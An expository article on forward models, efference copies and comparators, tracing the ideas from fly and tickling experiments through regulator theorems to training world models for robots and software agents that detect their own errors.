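# Forward Models and Comparators in Artificial Agents: Self-Monitoring and Error Correction

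## How forward models, efference copies and comparators work

A forward model takes the current state of a body or environment, together with an action, and predicts the state or observation that should follow. A comparator measures the difference between two signals, such as the outcome a forward model predicted and the outcome that sensors detect. Neuroscientists and psychologists use the two together to explain how people control their movements, notice their errors and tell their own actions from things that merely happen to them. Engineers can build both into a robot or software agent so that it checks its actions as it carries them out.

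### One action through the loop

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup 10 cm across a table but moves it only 7 cm. An inverse model takes the desired outcome, 10 cm, and computes the action that should produce it, here a pattern of motor torques lasting a fraction of a second. The command goes to the motors, and a copy of it, the efference copy, goes to the forward model. The forward model also receives the current state (the cup's position and the angles and speeds of the arm's joints) and predicts an outcome of 10 cm. The gripper slips as the arm moves, and the camera measures 7 cm. The comparator subtracts the measured distance from the predicted distance and outputs an error of 3 cm.

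The efference copy has to contain the command. If the forward model received the goal instead, it would predict 10 cm however badly the inverse model had chosen the torques, and the comparison would be much less useful.

*Internal models in the cerebellum* (Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, 1998) gives the standard account of this loop in people. It splits the forward model into two stages. A forward dynamic model predicts the next state of the arm, such as its position and velocity, and a forward output model converts that state into the sensory signals it should produce. The robot needs the same conversion because its camera delivers pixels, and a comparator cannot subtract pixels from centimetres. Either the forward model predicts the image, or another component works out the cup's position from the image before the comparison.

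### Three comparisons and two kinds of error

The loop contains the desired, predicted and observed outcomes, which can be compared in three pairs. In *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, Moore (2016) explains what each comparison does in human movement.

Comparing the desired state with the observed state is ordinary feedback control, which uses no forward model. The comparison gives the goal error, which is the difference between what the agent was to achieve and what its sensors observed. The controller issues a command, checks the error, and issues another command until the error disappears.

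An agent can compare the desired state with the predicted one before the arm moves. If the forward model predicts 7 cm of movement from a command that should produce 10 cm, the agent can change the command in advance. Bhushan and Shadmehr (1999) describe the output of this comparison as a measure of how far the arm is likely to end up from the desired state. The brain can use this measure to modify a command sooner than feedback from the moving arm would allow.

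The prediction error is the difference between what the forward model predicted and what happened. The goal is not part of this comparison.

The errors are easy to confuse because in the simplest failure they have the same value. Some variations on the cup separate them (all figures in centimetres):

| What happens | Desired | Predicted | Observed | Desired minus predicted | Prediction error | Goal error |
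|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command is right, but the gripper slips | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The command is too weak, and the forward model is accurate | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The command is too weak, but somebody nudges the cup | 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The columns obey a simple identity:

goal error = (desired − predicted) + (predicted − observed)

A monitor that checked only whether the goal was reached would not distinguish the slipping gripper from the weak command, even though the agent could have caught the weak command before moving. It would also count the nudged cup as a success. Checking only the prediction error would miss the weak command, because the forward model correctly predicted the failure.

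The same prediction error can have different causes. An error of three centimetres could come from a slipping gripper, a full cup where the model assumed an empty one, a badly trained forward model or a miscalibrated camera. Wolpert and colleagues propose narrowing down the cause by running several forward models side by side, each paired with an inverse model and suited to a different context. For the robot, one pair might fit full cups and another empty ones. The forward model with the smallest prediction error gets the most weight, so its paired inverse model contributes most to the next command. Before any movement there is no prediction error, so a separate component first estimates the context from sensory cues such as the look of the cup. The scheme works only for contexts that some model in the set already covers. If every model predicts badly, the agent can detect that something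 is wrong but learns little about the cause.

### Late feedback

The usual argument for a forward model is that feedback arrives late. If a hand moves at 1 metre per second and readings of its position take 100 milliseconds to reach the controller, the hand is always 10 cm ahead of the latest reading.

At that speed, when the cup has moved its 10 cm, the latest reading still shows it at the starting point, so a controller relying on that reading keeps pushing. By the time the readings show 10 cm, the cup is at 20 cm. The controller then drives it back, with the same lag, and may overshoot in the other direction.

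Franklin and Wolpert (2011), in *Computational Mechanisms of Sensorimotor Control*, put human sensory delays at around 100 milliseconds, longer for vision than for the sense of limb position. A command from the motor cortex needs about another 40 milliseconds to produce force in an arm muscle. Some rapid eye movements finish before any sensory information about them arrives, so feedback cannot guide them. In slower movements, the nervous system may correct errors that no longer exist, which can make the movement unstable. A forward model does not have to wait for feedback because it uses the efference copy, which is available as soon as the command is.

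Late feedback also complicates the comparator. If a hand is moving at 1 metre per second and the feedback on its position is 100 milliseconds old, comparing that feedback with a correct prediction of the hand's current position gives a false error of 10 cm. Wolpert and colleagues address this with the Smith predictor, a control scheme from engineering. An inner loop uses the fresh prediction for control. A second model, which represents the delay, holds the prediction back until the matching feedback arrives, and the comparator then compares the two. An agent that misjudges its sensor lag will therefore get false errors even from a perfect forward model, and these errors will be larger the faster it moves.

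Prediction and feedback need not compete. An agent can blend them, and the standard method for doing so is the Kalman filter, which for a system with linear dynamics and random noise gives the best linear estimate of the state. In discrete time a simple form is:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Ax̂ₜ + Buₜ + Kₜ(yₜ − Cx̂ₜ)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u the command and y the sensor reading. A and B describe how the state changes by itself and under the command, and C converts a state into the reading it should produce. The first two terms are the forward model. The bracketed term is a comparator. It subtracts the predicted reading from the observed one, which gives the prediction error with its sign reversed. The gain K sets how much of that difference goes into the new estimate, and it should be lower when the sensor is noisier. If the state is a single number, a prediction of 10 cm, a reading of 7 cm and a gain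 of 0.5 give a corrected estimate of 8.5 cm.

There is some evidence that people estimate the position of their limbs by combining a prediction based on the motor command with sensory feedback. In *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan had eight people each make 300 arm movements. They saw their arm briefly before the light went out, moved it along a line until they heard a tone, and then placed a cursor where they judged their unseen thumb to be. They tended to overestimate how far they had moved. The overestimate grew to about 0.9 cm in movements lasting one second and slowly shrank in longer ones, while the spread of the judgements rose for a second and then levelled off. Both patterns were reproduced by a Kalman filter that combined sensory feedback with a forward model that slightly exaggerated the effect of force. The error from this exaggeration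 accumulates early in the movement, and sensory feedback gradually corrects it. Simpler models that used only the senses or only the motor command did not fit. The evidence is indirect, because a good fit shows that the brain behaves as if it combined the two sources but not how it does so.

Many consider the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, the most likely site of a forward model. In a later experiment, which Franklin and Wolpert review, researchers applied a magnetic pulse over the cerebellum just before people broke off a slow movement to reach for a target. People made the errors one would expect if the brain had planned the reach from where the hand had been 140 milliseconds earlier.

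### From spinning flies to self-monitoring

The idea of comparing a copy of the command with sensory input is older than any of these models. Accounts of it usually start with two studies from 1950. One was *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, by Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, who worked on insects and other animals. *Das Reafferenzprinzip* distinguishes reafference, which is sensory change caused by the animal's own action, from exafference, which is sensory change with an outside cause. In von Holst's example, shaking a branch produces reafference in the receptors of the hand's skin and joints, while resting a hand on a branch that the wind is shaking produces exafference in the same receptors.

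*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes the fly experiment behind the distinction between self-caused and externally caused sensory input. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns its body to follow the stripes. When the fly turns by itself inside a stationary cylinder, the stripes sweep across its eyes in much the same way, but the reflex does not counteract the turn. The experimenters then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of its eyes. When the cylinder rotated, the fly now turned the wrong way, as expected. When the fly moved by itself in a stationary cylinder, it began to spin.

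A comparator explains the spinning. When the fly turns right at speed v, the image normally slides left at v. The prediction from the efference copy matches this motion, so the difference is zero and the reflex does not respond. With the head reversed, the image slides right at v while the prediction is still left at v, so the difference is 2v to the right. The reflex responds as it would to a cylinder turning right, by turning the fly further right, which increases the mismatch again.

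In the same year, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry published a study of the turning movements that appear in animals with inverted vision. He called the internal signal "corollary discharge", a term many authors still use for much the same thing as an efference copy. Half a century of work on motor control then turned the proposal into explicit models, though researchers still dispute how far the brain sends such a copy or needs one. In 1998 Wolpert and colleagues acknowledged that there was not yet direct evidence for a forward model in the cerebellum. Support from brain imaging and anatomy had grown by the time of *The Forward Model* (Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea, 2021). The anatomical support is that the cerebellum receives both motor commands and sensory feedback. *The Forward Model* still presents its diagram of the circuit as hypothetical.

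In 1992 the psychologist Chris Frith applied the comparator, an idea from motor control, to self-monitoring. He proposed that a central monitor uses knowledge of a person's own intentions or commands to recognise the sensory results as self-produced. In Moore's version of the theory, a match between predicted and actual outcome produces a sense of agency, the experience of oneself as the cause of an event, and a mismatch removes it. A fault in this mechanism might explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force moves their limbs. One patient Moore quotes said of picking up a pen, "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." Critics of this extension include Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius, who argue in *A match does not make a sense* that detecting a match is not sufficient for a sense of agency.

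### Why people cannot tickle themselves

The best-known test of the comparator in people involves tickling. If the brain predicts the touch its own movement will cause, and weakens the sensation more the better the prediction matches the touch, a self-produced touch should feel weak. Making the prediction less accurate should bring the tickle back, even if the touch itself stays the same.

Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, tested this with two robots. Participants moved the arm of one robot with the left hand, and a second robot reproduced the movement as a touch on the right palm. With no delay, people rated the touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch from a robot acting by itself. The experimenters then delayed the touch by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Ratings of tickliness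 rose progressively as the delay increased from 0 to 200 milliseconds. In a separate condition, they also rose when the touch ran at an angle of 30, 60 or 90 degrees to the hand's movement.

The design rules out the simpler explanation that the brain dulls all touch while the body is moving, because the left hand made the same movement throughout and the right palm received the same stimulus. Only the relation between them changed. *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) states that the dampening must rest on specific predictions about time and place. However, the experimenters collected ratings and did not record the prediction, so the claim that tickliness is proportional to the prediction error is their interpretation.

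The prediction can also change with experience. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, people exposed to a constant delay between their movement and the resulting touch came to find delayed touches less ticklish and immediate touches more ticklish. This adaptation is useful to an agent whose sensors have slowed down, but it can also make a comparator miss a persistent fault once the forward model has learned to predict it.

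### World models in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually call a learned forward model of the environment a world model. Like a forward model in motor control, it takes a state and an action and predicts the next state or observation. An agent can use it to choose between possible actions by predicting their results without performing them. Wolpert and colleagues list the same use among the jobs a forward model could do for the brain, and they credit the idea to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two founders of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

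A forward model in motor control mainly covers the body and how its movements affect the senses, whereas a world model covers whatever affects the agent's next observation, including other agents, the weather and falling objects. This changes what a prediction error means. Suppose the robot's cup is on a conveyor belt that carries it back 3 cm during the movement. A forward model of the arm alone predicts 10 cm, but the camera measures 7 cm. The 3 cm error is the belt's contribution, which is exafference. A world model that has learned about the belt predicts 7 cm, so its prediction error is zero even though an outside cause produced part of the result.

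Wilkins and Stathis observe that AI research rarely makes the distinction explicit. They give the example of a two-legged robot that learned its forward model on flat ground and used the error to stay upright on slopes. The model had absorbed Earth's gravity as if it were an effect of the robot's own actions, and on Mars it would fail. Their remedy is to have the agent compare acting with doing nothing. For an action a and a "null action" ∅, the average self-caused effect on the next observation X′ is

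δ(a) = E[X′(a)] − E[X′(∅)]

where E stands for the average. On the belt, acting leaves the cup at +7 cm and doing nothing leaves it at −3 cm, so the arm's own contribution is 10 cm. The calculation assumes that the outside influence is the same whatever the agent does. If the arm lifts the cup clear of the belt, that assumption breaks down and so does the subtraction.

The comparator is the other main difference. Training a world model nearly always involves comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes and adjusting the model to shrink the gap. Once training ends, many agents stop making that comparison. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, for example, searches through possible futures in its learned model, makes a move, encodes the new position from scratch and searches again, without checking the new position against the one the model predicted. Other systems use each observation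 to correct an internal state, much as a Kalman filter does, but produce no signal that something has gone wrong. An agent can therefore plan with a very good forward model at every step and still be unable to detect that its last action did not do what the model predicted.

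## Deciding whether an agent needs a forward model

Most of the theorems that seem to prove that every capable agent must have a forward model define "model" in a way that requires much less. These theorems come from cybernetics, control theory and machine learning, and their definitions differ. If every capable agent had to have a forward model, a designer would not need to decide whether to include one.

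### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), who use three variables to describe regulation in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. S is the state of the system, such as the weather outside a house. R is the regulator's response, such as a heater setting. Z is the outcome, here the indoor temperature, which S and R determine together. The regulator observes S and picks R, possibly at random. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

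Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response R to the same state S, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Suppose that on frosty days a regulator sometimes picks a setting that leads to 20 °C and sometimes one that leads to 18 °C. The outcomes would be less spread out if on those days it always picked whichever temperature is already more common overall, so a regulator that mixes the two cannot be optimal. An optimal regulator may still alternate between settings that lead to the same temperature, but a simpler one would use just one of them and do equally well.

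Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model only in the sense that its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". The mapping need not carry any information about the system, as Thobani (2024) shows in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. If a golf green slopes so that every putt ends up in the hole, the simplest successful golfer holds the putter at one fixed angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. That angle is a constant function of the hole's position, so by this definition it is a model of the hole's position.

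The proof falls short of the title in other ways too. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome, so a heater that held a room at exactly 60 °C would count as a perfect regulator. The regulator has direct access to S, so it doesn't have to infer S from sensors. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. The proof also doesn't require the regulator to predict anything.

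In 2021, John Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator first receives data X about the system and stores a summary M. It later receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and it must respond using only M and Y. Suppose the robot from the cup example can look at a table for one second before the lights go out, and is told which object to fetch only afterwards. It has to remember where all the objects are, because it could be asked for any of them.

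Wentworth's main condition is that the possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data would justify different beliefs about the system, at least one task has a different best response under each. If this condition holds, the regulator is optimal, and M holds no more information than the regulator needs, then M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to each state of the system after seeing the data.

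This deserves the name "model" much more, because the regulator stores and uses it. The conditions are hard to meet, since real agents are neither optimal nor perfectly economical. The stored information is also closer to the state estimate in a Kalman filter than to a forward model. The robot could store the position of every cup without being able to predict what a push would do to one, unless the unknowns in S include the physics of pushing.

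### The internal model principle

A related result in control engineering is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham set out in 1976. It concerns controllers that cancel a disturbance completely while receiving only an error signal. For example, a cruise control holding a car at 100 km/h on a long, steady climb has to make the engine deliver more power than on the flat. Once the speed is right, the error is zero and doesn't indicate how much more power is needed. The controller has to hold that amount internally, usually by adding up past errors. To cancel an oscillating disturbance, it would need an internal part that oscillates at the same frequency.

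Thobani examines a more general version that Wonham published in 2018, which makes four assumptions:

- The state of the outside world determines the states of the controller and of whatever it controls.
- Somebody who saw the controller's whole sequence of states during perfect regulation could work out the state in which the outside world began.
- The system settles, at least in the long run, into a set of good states.
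- While the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.

Each state of the outside world therefore has its own controller state, and the controller moves through a matching sequence of states by following its own rule.

Even if one accepts this as a model, it represents only the disturbance, which for the cruise control is the hill, and does not take the agent's own action as an input. In von Holst and Mittelstaedt's terms, it covers exafference, but a forward model has to cover reafference.

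Thobani argues that the definition is too loose even for disturbances. The spring in a bicycle's suspension can meet all four assumptions because its length follows the height of the ground under the wheel. But the ground is simply pushing the spring. Without the ground, the spring would give no information about the bumps ahead.

One could require that the outside world stop influencing the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach for good, while a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock also gives off regular radioactive emissions, which act as a clock. Its position and clock together determine which wave is breaking at any moment, so one can sort the rock's states into a "high" group and a "low" group that match the waves perfectly, but only if one already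 knows the waves.

Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions about the target system that an agent can use to guide its actions. Unlike the spring and the rock, the cup robot's forward model meets this condition, since it outputs a distance that the robot can use to change a command.

### Models that an observer supplies

Some researchers prefer to keep the loose sense of "model" and say openly that it depends on the observer. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for every good regulator in a deterministic setting. A situation is a state of the agent together with a state of its environment. An observer picks a set of good situations, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good situations include some group that the system never leaves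 once it is inside.

The observer can then assign a belief to each internal state of the agent. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that accompany x in that group. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the reading.

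The model behind this reasoning has the form of a forward model, because it takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a sensor reading. But the observer supplies this model. For a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, the attributed beliefs would track something real. But the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore always has the same "belief". Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers might as well start by building a model.

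### What a general agent has to know

A stronger argument is based on what an agent can achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that questioning a sufficiently general agent about its choices is enough to reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness, based on its goal and what has happened so far.

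Goals consist of sub-goals that the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. If a goal offers alternatives joined by "or", its depth is that of the longest alternative. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time.

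The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a push moves the cup to the next square with an unknown probability P, and the robot can always bring the cup back and try again. A researcher tells the robot either to raise its arm and then succeed in at most k of 25 pushes, or to lower its arm and then succeed in more than k. The robot's first movement shows which alternative it has chosen. The researcher repeats this for every k from 0 to 25 and notes where the choice changes.

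If P is 0.8, the chance of more than 19 successes is about 62%, so at k = 19 the best robot lowers its arm. The chance of more than 20 is 42%, so at k = 20 it raises its arm. From the switch at 20, the researcher can estimate P as 20/25, or 0.8, without observing any pushes. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, because lowering its arm at k = 20 would be right 42% of the time, which is less than nine-tenths of the 58% for raising it.

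In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening movement takes one. Some values show how the bound behaves:

| Goal depth n | Attempts | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fewer than one | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
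| 501 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 451 | 225 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The guarantee is uninformative at depth 2, because always guessing 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. It becomes informative as the goals get longer. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals 451 steps deep has to encode the probability to within 0.11.

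The last row matters most for error detection. If the gripper drops the cup once in a hundred pushes, an error of 0.02 is twice the probability of a drop, so the agent could treat a drop as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn rare transitions, but these include the rare failures that a designer would want a comparator to detect.

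Another serious limit is the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. This excludes a robot that can smash a cup, because no action can restore the cup. The proof depends on repeating the same attempt as often as necessary, so it does not cover irreversible mistakes, where predicting an action's outcome before taking it would be most valuable.

The breadth of an agent's goals is the main reason its policy can contain a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A policy for one fixed goal that depends only on the current state would be a list of 20 choices, which takes about 46 bits to write down. That is too few to specify the environment's 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that accepts thousands of goals has a different list for each, and together the lists can contain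 the whole model.

In the experiment, the agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with more data could handle deeper goals. All of them failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests the result does not depend on near-perfect agents, although the environment had only 20 states, far fewer than a robot's camera can show.

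Their second theorem covers agents whose goals all concern the very next state. Nobody can derive a useful limit on any transition probability from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If a firm push moves the cup more often than a gentle one, the agent should push firmly, whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 5% and 4%. So good performance by a controller that only picks the best next step is not evidence that it has a world model.

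### Randomness and partial observation

Real robots do not see the full state of the world, and many policies involve chance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. Randomness makes an agent's choices less informative. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options in an either-or goal would pick the better one at least half the time, but an observer would learn nothing from its choices. The proof therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and its error bound is looser. With 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 instead of 0.11.

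The result for partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. After its opening move, such an agent can do no better than act at random until it happens to have made all the attempts, and it may reach its goal without ever finding out. It only needs to know which half of the goal is more likely to come true, and that depends on P. The conclusion fails if the goals refer to observations instead, as Cifuentes points out, because an agent that cannot tell any states apart can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also break the result.

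Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, give a result closer to what a robot could use. It applies to POMDPs, which are decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. The result again assumes that the agent can return to its starting situation, at least approximately, so that a researcher can probe it repeatedly from the same history. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. A comparator needs this kind of prediction because it can only compare predictions with observations.

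Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. In the original method, a goal such as "exactly 20 successes in 25" has 53,130 alternatives when written out as sequences. For agents that do not randomise, two alternatives are enough, such as seven successes in a row or a single failure. If P = 0.8, an optimal agent prefers seven successes to one failure but prefers one failure to eight successes. From those two choices, we can infer that P is between about 0.80 and 0.81.

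### Doing without a model

The best-known case against building models comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by continually sensing and acting, without learning any explicit representation. Accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, and an agent that plans with a model is limited by the model's accuracy. An agent that senses the world again instead of predicting it avoids both problems. Virgo and colleagues note that researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model.

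A room thermostat is the simplest example. It compares the measured temperature with the set temperature and turns the heating on or off, so it has a comparator for the goal error but no forward model.

Conant and Ashby call control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", because the error has to occur before anything can correct it. Their example is a cow, which produces more heat when its blood cools. But if icy air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already sensed the cold. The example shows the value of acting early, but the cow need not predict its temperature to do this, since a fixed link from cold skin to heat production would have the same effect.

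Brooks's approach works best when sensors are fast, mistakes do little harm and the agent can try again. It is weaker when feedback lags behind the movement. The agent also cannot observe the result of an action before taking it, and a robot about to push a glass towards the edge of a table needs to know that result in advance.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true in the sense that training an agent to handle many long goals must also teach it how its environment behaves. But it does not refute Brooks on design, because an engineer can still train a policy without building a separate model and let the policy learn whatever it needs to know about the environment during training.

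### Implicit and built-in models

The conference version of Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) is titled *General agents need world models*, while the other version has "contain" instead of "need". "Contain" describes the result better, because Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

Suppose a slower heating system, such as an underfloor heater, warms the room by another 1 °C after it switches off. A thermostat that switches it off at 20 °C will overshoot to 21 °C, so an installer who knows this sets the thermostat to 19 °C. No part of the thermostat outputs a predicted temperature, but anybody who knows that it switches the heater off at 19 °C and that the room then settles at 20 °C can work out that the floor supplies one more degree. The theorem uses the same kind of inference, in which a policy and the goals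 it achieves reveal a fact about the environment.

Suppose somebody opens a window just after the heater switches off, and the room stays at 19 °C. The thermostat cannot detect that the extra degree never came, because its knowledge of that degree is only implicit in its switching point. To detect the error, it would need a component that predicts 20 °C and another that compares the prediction with the reading.

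The same holds for a trained policy. Extracting its model means giving it thousands of artificial goals. In the 20-state environment, the method in the proof would require up to 26 queries for each of 2,000 transition probabilities, or up to 52,000 in all. An engineer could do this once and store the answers, but they would then be a separate forward model that someone had to add. Richens and colleagues hope that better versions of the method will help people oversee agents whose environments they do not understand.

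Researchers can also look for implicit models inside a network by training a second, smaller model, called a probe, to extract facts from the network's internal activity, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. Richens and colleagues point out that probes can reveal knowledge that isn't apparent from behaviour, for instance when an agent knows its environment but plans badly. However, probes typically recover the present state, and a forward model must also predict the next one.

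An agent can have a forward model without a comparator, as MuZero does. A general policy may have neither, even if it contains enough information to reconstruct its whole environment.

An agent can therefore do without a forward model if it only has to correct goal errors, its sensors are fast, and its actions are reversible. An agent that has to detect prediction errors needs a component that outputs the expected result before the actual result arrives, however capable its policy is. No theorem settles the cases in between, where the decision depends on how much the agent measurably gains from consulting an explicit model. For a regulator deciding whether to require a forward model, it also depends on whether a simpler monitor would catch the same faults.

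## Building the forward model and giving it the agent's own commands

Engineers train a forward model on a log of what an agent observed, what command it issued, and what it observed next. For the cup robot, one entry might hold a camera image and the joint angles, the torques sent to the motors, and the image and angles 50 milliseconds later.

### Recording what the agent did

The log should record the commands that reached the motors. Some robots have a safety layer that weakens or blocks the policy's commands, and a model trained on the commands from before that layer will learn that strong pushes sometimes do nothing. Because sensors lag, the model also needs every command issued since the latest reading was taken. If a robot issues a command every 20 milliseconds and its camera lags by 100 milliseconds, the model needs the last five commands to predict where the cup is now.

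A forward model can learn the wrong effect of a command even from an accurate log. Suppose a human operator pushes full cups hard and empty cups gently, so that both move 10 cm, and the camera cannot see into the cups. A model trained on this log will predict that a cup moves 10 cm however hard it is pushed. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that an unobserved condition may influence both the choice of action and the outcome. One remedy is to have the robot choose some of its commands at random, since a random push cannot depend on what is in the cup.

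Random commands also put some mistakes into the log. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that driving models trained only on safe, expert driving tend to fail on hazardous behaviour. Similarly, a forward model that has seen only good pushes may predict a good result for a bad one, and a self-monitoring agent needs to predict the results of bad pushes correctly.

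### Choosing what to predict

A forward model can predict the next camera image pixel by pixel. People can easily inspect such a prediction, but it takes a lot of computation, much of it spent on shadows and textures irrelevant to the task. A model can instead predict a structured state, such as the cup's position in centimetres. Its errors are then in physical units, but somebody has to decide in advance which quantities matter, and the robot has to measure them.

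Many recent systems predict learned features. An encoder, which is a neural network that trains alongside the predictor, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the predictor works on those numbers. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the training loss as:

loss = average of ‖P(E(o), g(a)) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

Here o is the current observation, a the action and o′ the next observation. E is the encoder, and g puts the action into a form that the predictor P can use. The squared term measures the gap between the predicted features and the actual features of o′. An encoder that turned every image into the same numbers would reduce this gap to zero but be useless, so the second term, R, with weight λ, keeps the features from collapsing like this.

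This two-term loss comes from *LeWorldModel* (2026), whose model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. For control tasks like those in its experiments, the computing power needed to train a forward model is no longer much of a reason to go without one.

Features can make error detection worse, though. If the encoder does not represent hairline cracks, a push that cracks the cup leaves the predicted and observed features identical, so a comparator using those features cannot detect the damage.

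A forward model trained to minimize squared error predicts poorly when the same push can have two outcomes. If the cup slides 10 cm half the time and sticks the other half, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 5 cm. The cup never slides 5 cm, so the comparator would find an error of 5 cm after every push. A model that outputs a probability for each outcome avoids this.

Software agents receive much of their feedback as text, so their forward model can be a language model that predicts the next reply. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven domains, including web search and programming. In one of its examples, the agent runs a Python script, and the model must infer from the array sizes that the computer will run out of memory. The usual loss is −log p(o′ | o, a), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual reply o′ after observation o and action a. A reply given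 a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the loss, and one given 1% adds 4.6.

The exact reply is often a poor target. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may print nothing informative. A model could correctly predict the empty reply without predicting that the file will be gone. Other replies contain details that no model could predict, such as arbitrary item numbers. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) therefore allows the target to be a summary of the reply or a description of what changed. The model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) learned to describe the next state without the item numbers. A description of the change is generally the better target for an agent that checks its own work, but the agent then has to look for the change, for instance by listing the folder after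 the deletion.

### How far ahead to predict

A model that predicts one step can predict many by taking its own output as the next input, but this also feeds its errors into later predictions. Suppose each step is right 98% of the time, the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. The chance that 20 steps in a row are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. It falls to 36% after 50 steps and 13% after 100. For the chance of getting 20 steps right to stay above 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

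This sum treats every prediction as simply right or wrong. For quantities such as position, the size of the error matters, and so does what the environment does to it. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states. After H steps the error is at most:

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

When L is above 1, this grows roughly like εLᴴ/(L − 1), the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives. With a one-step error of 0.1 cm, the limit after 20 steps depends heavily on L:

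| L | Example | Largest error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The cup settles into a dip | 0.9 cm |
| 1.0 | The cup slides across a flat table | 2.0 cm |
| 1.1 | The cup slides off a ridge | 5.7 cm |

*SmallWorlds* (2025) found that prediction error can grow or fall over longer horizons. One model's error was low over short horizons but then grew exponentially. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell at long horizons, probably because the object had come to rest. Low error on single steps is therefore only weak evidence that a model will be accurate over many steps.

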